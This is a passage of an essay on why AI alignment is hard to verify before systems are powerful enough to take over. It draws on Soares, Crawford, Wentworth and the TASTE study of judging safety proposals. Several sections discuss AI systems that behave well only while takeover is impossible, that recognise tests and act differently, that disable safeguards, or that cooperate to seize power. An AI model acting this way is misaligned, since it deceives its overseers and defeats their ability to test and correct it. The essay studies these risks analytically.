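A simple model shows why it matters how much of the risk comes from problems visible in weaker systems. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50% before any safety work, and each round of experiments halves the part of the risk that comes from such problems. If that part is 45 of the 50 percentage points, five rounds reduce the total to about 6%. If it is only 25, the same five rounds leave about 26%, nearly all of it from problems that don't appear in weaker systems. Christiano and Yudkowsky can therefore agree about the value of experiments and still disagree widely about the danger.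 The numbers here are invented, and neither side can measure the real ones.

Success in old conditions is good evidence about new ones only when there is reason to think the same rules apply. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, illustrates this with Newton's laws in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. The laws passed countless tests and are accurate enough to put a satellite into orbit, as Clarke assumed. But they would fail for a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light, and the only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

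Soares compares testing an AI before it is able to take over to testing a future dictator by letting him play dictator of a small town. He may behave well because the townspeople can remove him, so the test doesn't show what he would do with an army. Gradual training doesn't fully solve this problem. Even if a system's abilities increase smoothly, at some point its chance of getting away with a takeover changes from negligible to real, and it may have behaved well before then because the chance was negligible.

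Some researchers hope to avoid relying on a single try. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes safeguards that let developers notice and correct a misaligned early system. This is sensible, but the safeguards have to survive the faults they are meant to correct, as the loss of Viking 1 shows. A misaligned system might also disable them deliberately.

Carlsmith suggests trying to prevent the critical situation from arising. If power stays widely distributed and defences keep improving, perhaps no single AI system will ever be able to take over. He thinks this is worth working towards, but warns that people may need some powerful AI systems to guard against others, and that all these systems might be able to take over if they cooperated. Preventing them from communicating could help, but it wouldn't stop many systems from seeking power separately at about the same time, perhaps because a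 war had made everyone vulnerable.

A commenter on *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* thinks that optimists often ask whether people *could* solve alignment, while pessimists ask whether they *will*. This difference explains some of the disagreement. An argument that a solution exists is evidence only that people could solve alignment. The record of engineers who got only one attempt is relevant to whether people will solve it.

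### What the Wrights learned before they flew

In *Developing a technology with safety in mind* (The Roots of Progress), Jason Crawford suggests the Wright brothers as a model for developing a dangerous technology. They worked on control before they added an engine, flew their gliders as kites, stayed close to the ground and chose a beach with soft sand. Crawford also stresses that they learned by trial and error, because no theory was good enough to guide them. They still couldn't make flying perfectly safe, and in 1908 Orville crashed during a demonstration, killing his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge. Crawford doesn't claim that the same approach would work for AI.

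John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that "trial and error" is misleading. Testing an aeroplane that nobody could control was very dangerous, so the Wright brothers had to get most of their information by studying birds, flying kites, measuring small wings in a wind tunnel and testing parts separately. He wants alignment researchers to look for their own equivalents of the kite and the wind tunnel.

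Wentworth is right about where most of the information came from, but the rest was essential. Free flight revealed the wrong-way turn that the kite's ropes had hidden, and circling in the powered machine revealed another fault. In both cases a safer test had missed the problem, and the Wrights survived to fix it. A commenter on Soares's essay adds that they also put much of their effort into making the gliders fly better, which made control easier to study. AI researchers who want to copy them may also find that a system has to be fairly capable before anyone can learn how to control it.

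The Wrights also knew what could kill them. Developers can't design tests for a danger that nobody has noticed. Crawford contrasts the Wrights with early X-ray technicians, who didn't know their machines were harming them. They adjusted the machines with their bare hands, and many later lost their hands.

### Systems that recognise a test

Unlike the plasma in ZETA, an AI system may have a model of the people measuring it, and can behave differently when its input looks like a test. ZETA's neutrons misled physicists for a few months in 1958, but the plasma behaved the same way when Basil Rose examined it more closely. German soldiers adapted to British tanks by widening their trenches, but they weren't part of the machine that the British were testing.

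Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading language models could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people. OpenAI's safety report on one of its models, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), discusses cases in which a model reasons about how it will be graded. Six days after publishing the report, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and advised readers to interpret the results alongside the evidence that the model recognises evaluations.

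A good test result can be worth much less if an AI system recognises the test and behaves well because of it. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a system has a dangerous hidden tendency, and they have a test that would expose it 95% of the time. If the system passes, the chance falls to about 0.6%. Now suppose the system recognises the test 80% of the time and behaves well whenever it does. The test then exposes the tendency only 19% of the time, and a pass reduces the chance only to about 8%. Repeating the test doesn't help if the system recognises it for the same reason each time.

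A system may recognise a test and still behave as it would have anyway, so recognition isn't evidence of bad intentions. Developers can make tests more realistic or look for signs of recognition inside the network. But for the systems that matter most, good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence than thirteen nearly identical magnets are for SPARC.

### Competing with cheaper methods

AI designs compete with rivals, as the nuclear aeroplane did with the ballistic missile, but the consequence of losing is different. The aeroplane's failure wasted about a billion dollars. If a safe AI design loses to a more capable but unsafe one, the unsafe one gets built, and the safe design protects nobody, even if everything its inventors said about it was true.

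Dung and Mai use "safety tax" to mean whatever developers give up for safety, including performance. Their extreme example is a rule against building anything better than the AI of 2010. Such systems couldn't cause a catastrophe, but too many people would have reasons to break the rule. Dung and Mai also expect Scientist AI to be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, though Bengio disputes this. Amplification is expensive because a person has to split up every task. Companies therefore have the least reason to adopt the methods that share the fewest weaknesses with current practice. Dung and Mai suggest that well-funded public projects might pursue these methods instead.

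Commercial pressure may help with some problems. Marks argued that many products will depend on solving them, since nobody can sell an AI system for running a power grid if it keeps doing unsafe things. Training on human ratings supports his view, because companies adopted it partly to make their models more useful. But Christiano warns that people will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment. Both can be right, because companies will fix failures that customers notice, such as a model insulting them or cutting off their electricity, but customers can't notice a tendency that appears only when a system has a chance to take over.

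### Can anyone pick the good proposals?

If final tests are dangerous and earlier tests may mislead, people have to choose between proposals partly by judgement. Soares doubts that regulators could tell real solutions from fake ones while the field has so little settled theory. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models make a much simpler version of this choice.

The model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals for experiments in AI safety. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers rating each proposal. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Among revised judgements made with strong confidence, agreement rose to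 68%.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Fable 5 was therefore only narrowly better than chance, and the other models couldn't be distinguished from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

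Part of the models' trouble was that they gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered its question, although their instructions warned against this. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which means it did much worse than chance on the other 18. Better instructions or training might fix this bias. A commenter on *TASTE* also objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models couldn't search the web.

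The 77% is therefore an estimate of how often experts agree with one another in the clearest cases. It isn't a success rate, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked. Experts can agree and be wrong, and a judge who matched the leading AI researchers of 1975 perfectly would have rejected neural networks. The most common reason for disagreement, at 23%, was that researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations or how future AI systems would behave. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about these same questions.

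In other studies that Baig and colleagues cite, researchers instead scored judgement by outcomes such as later citations or experimental results. Nobody can score a proposal for a new architecture this way until somebody has paid to build it, and even then, scoring it for the failures that Yudkowsky worries about may be impossible.
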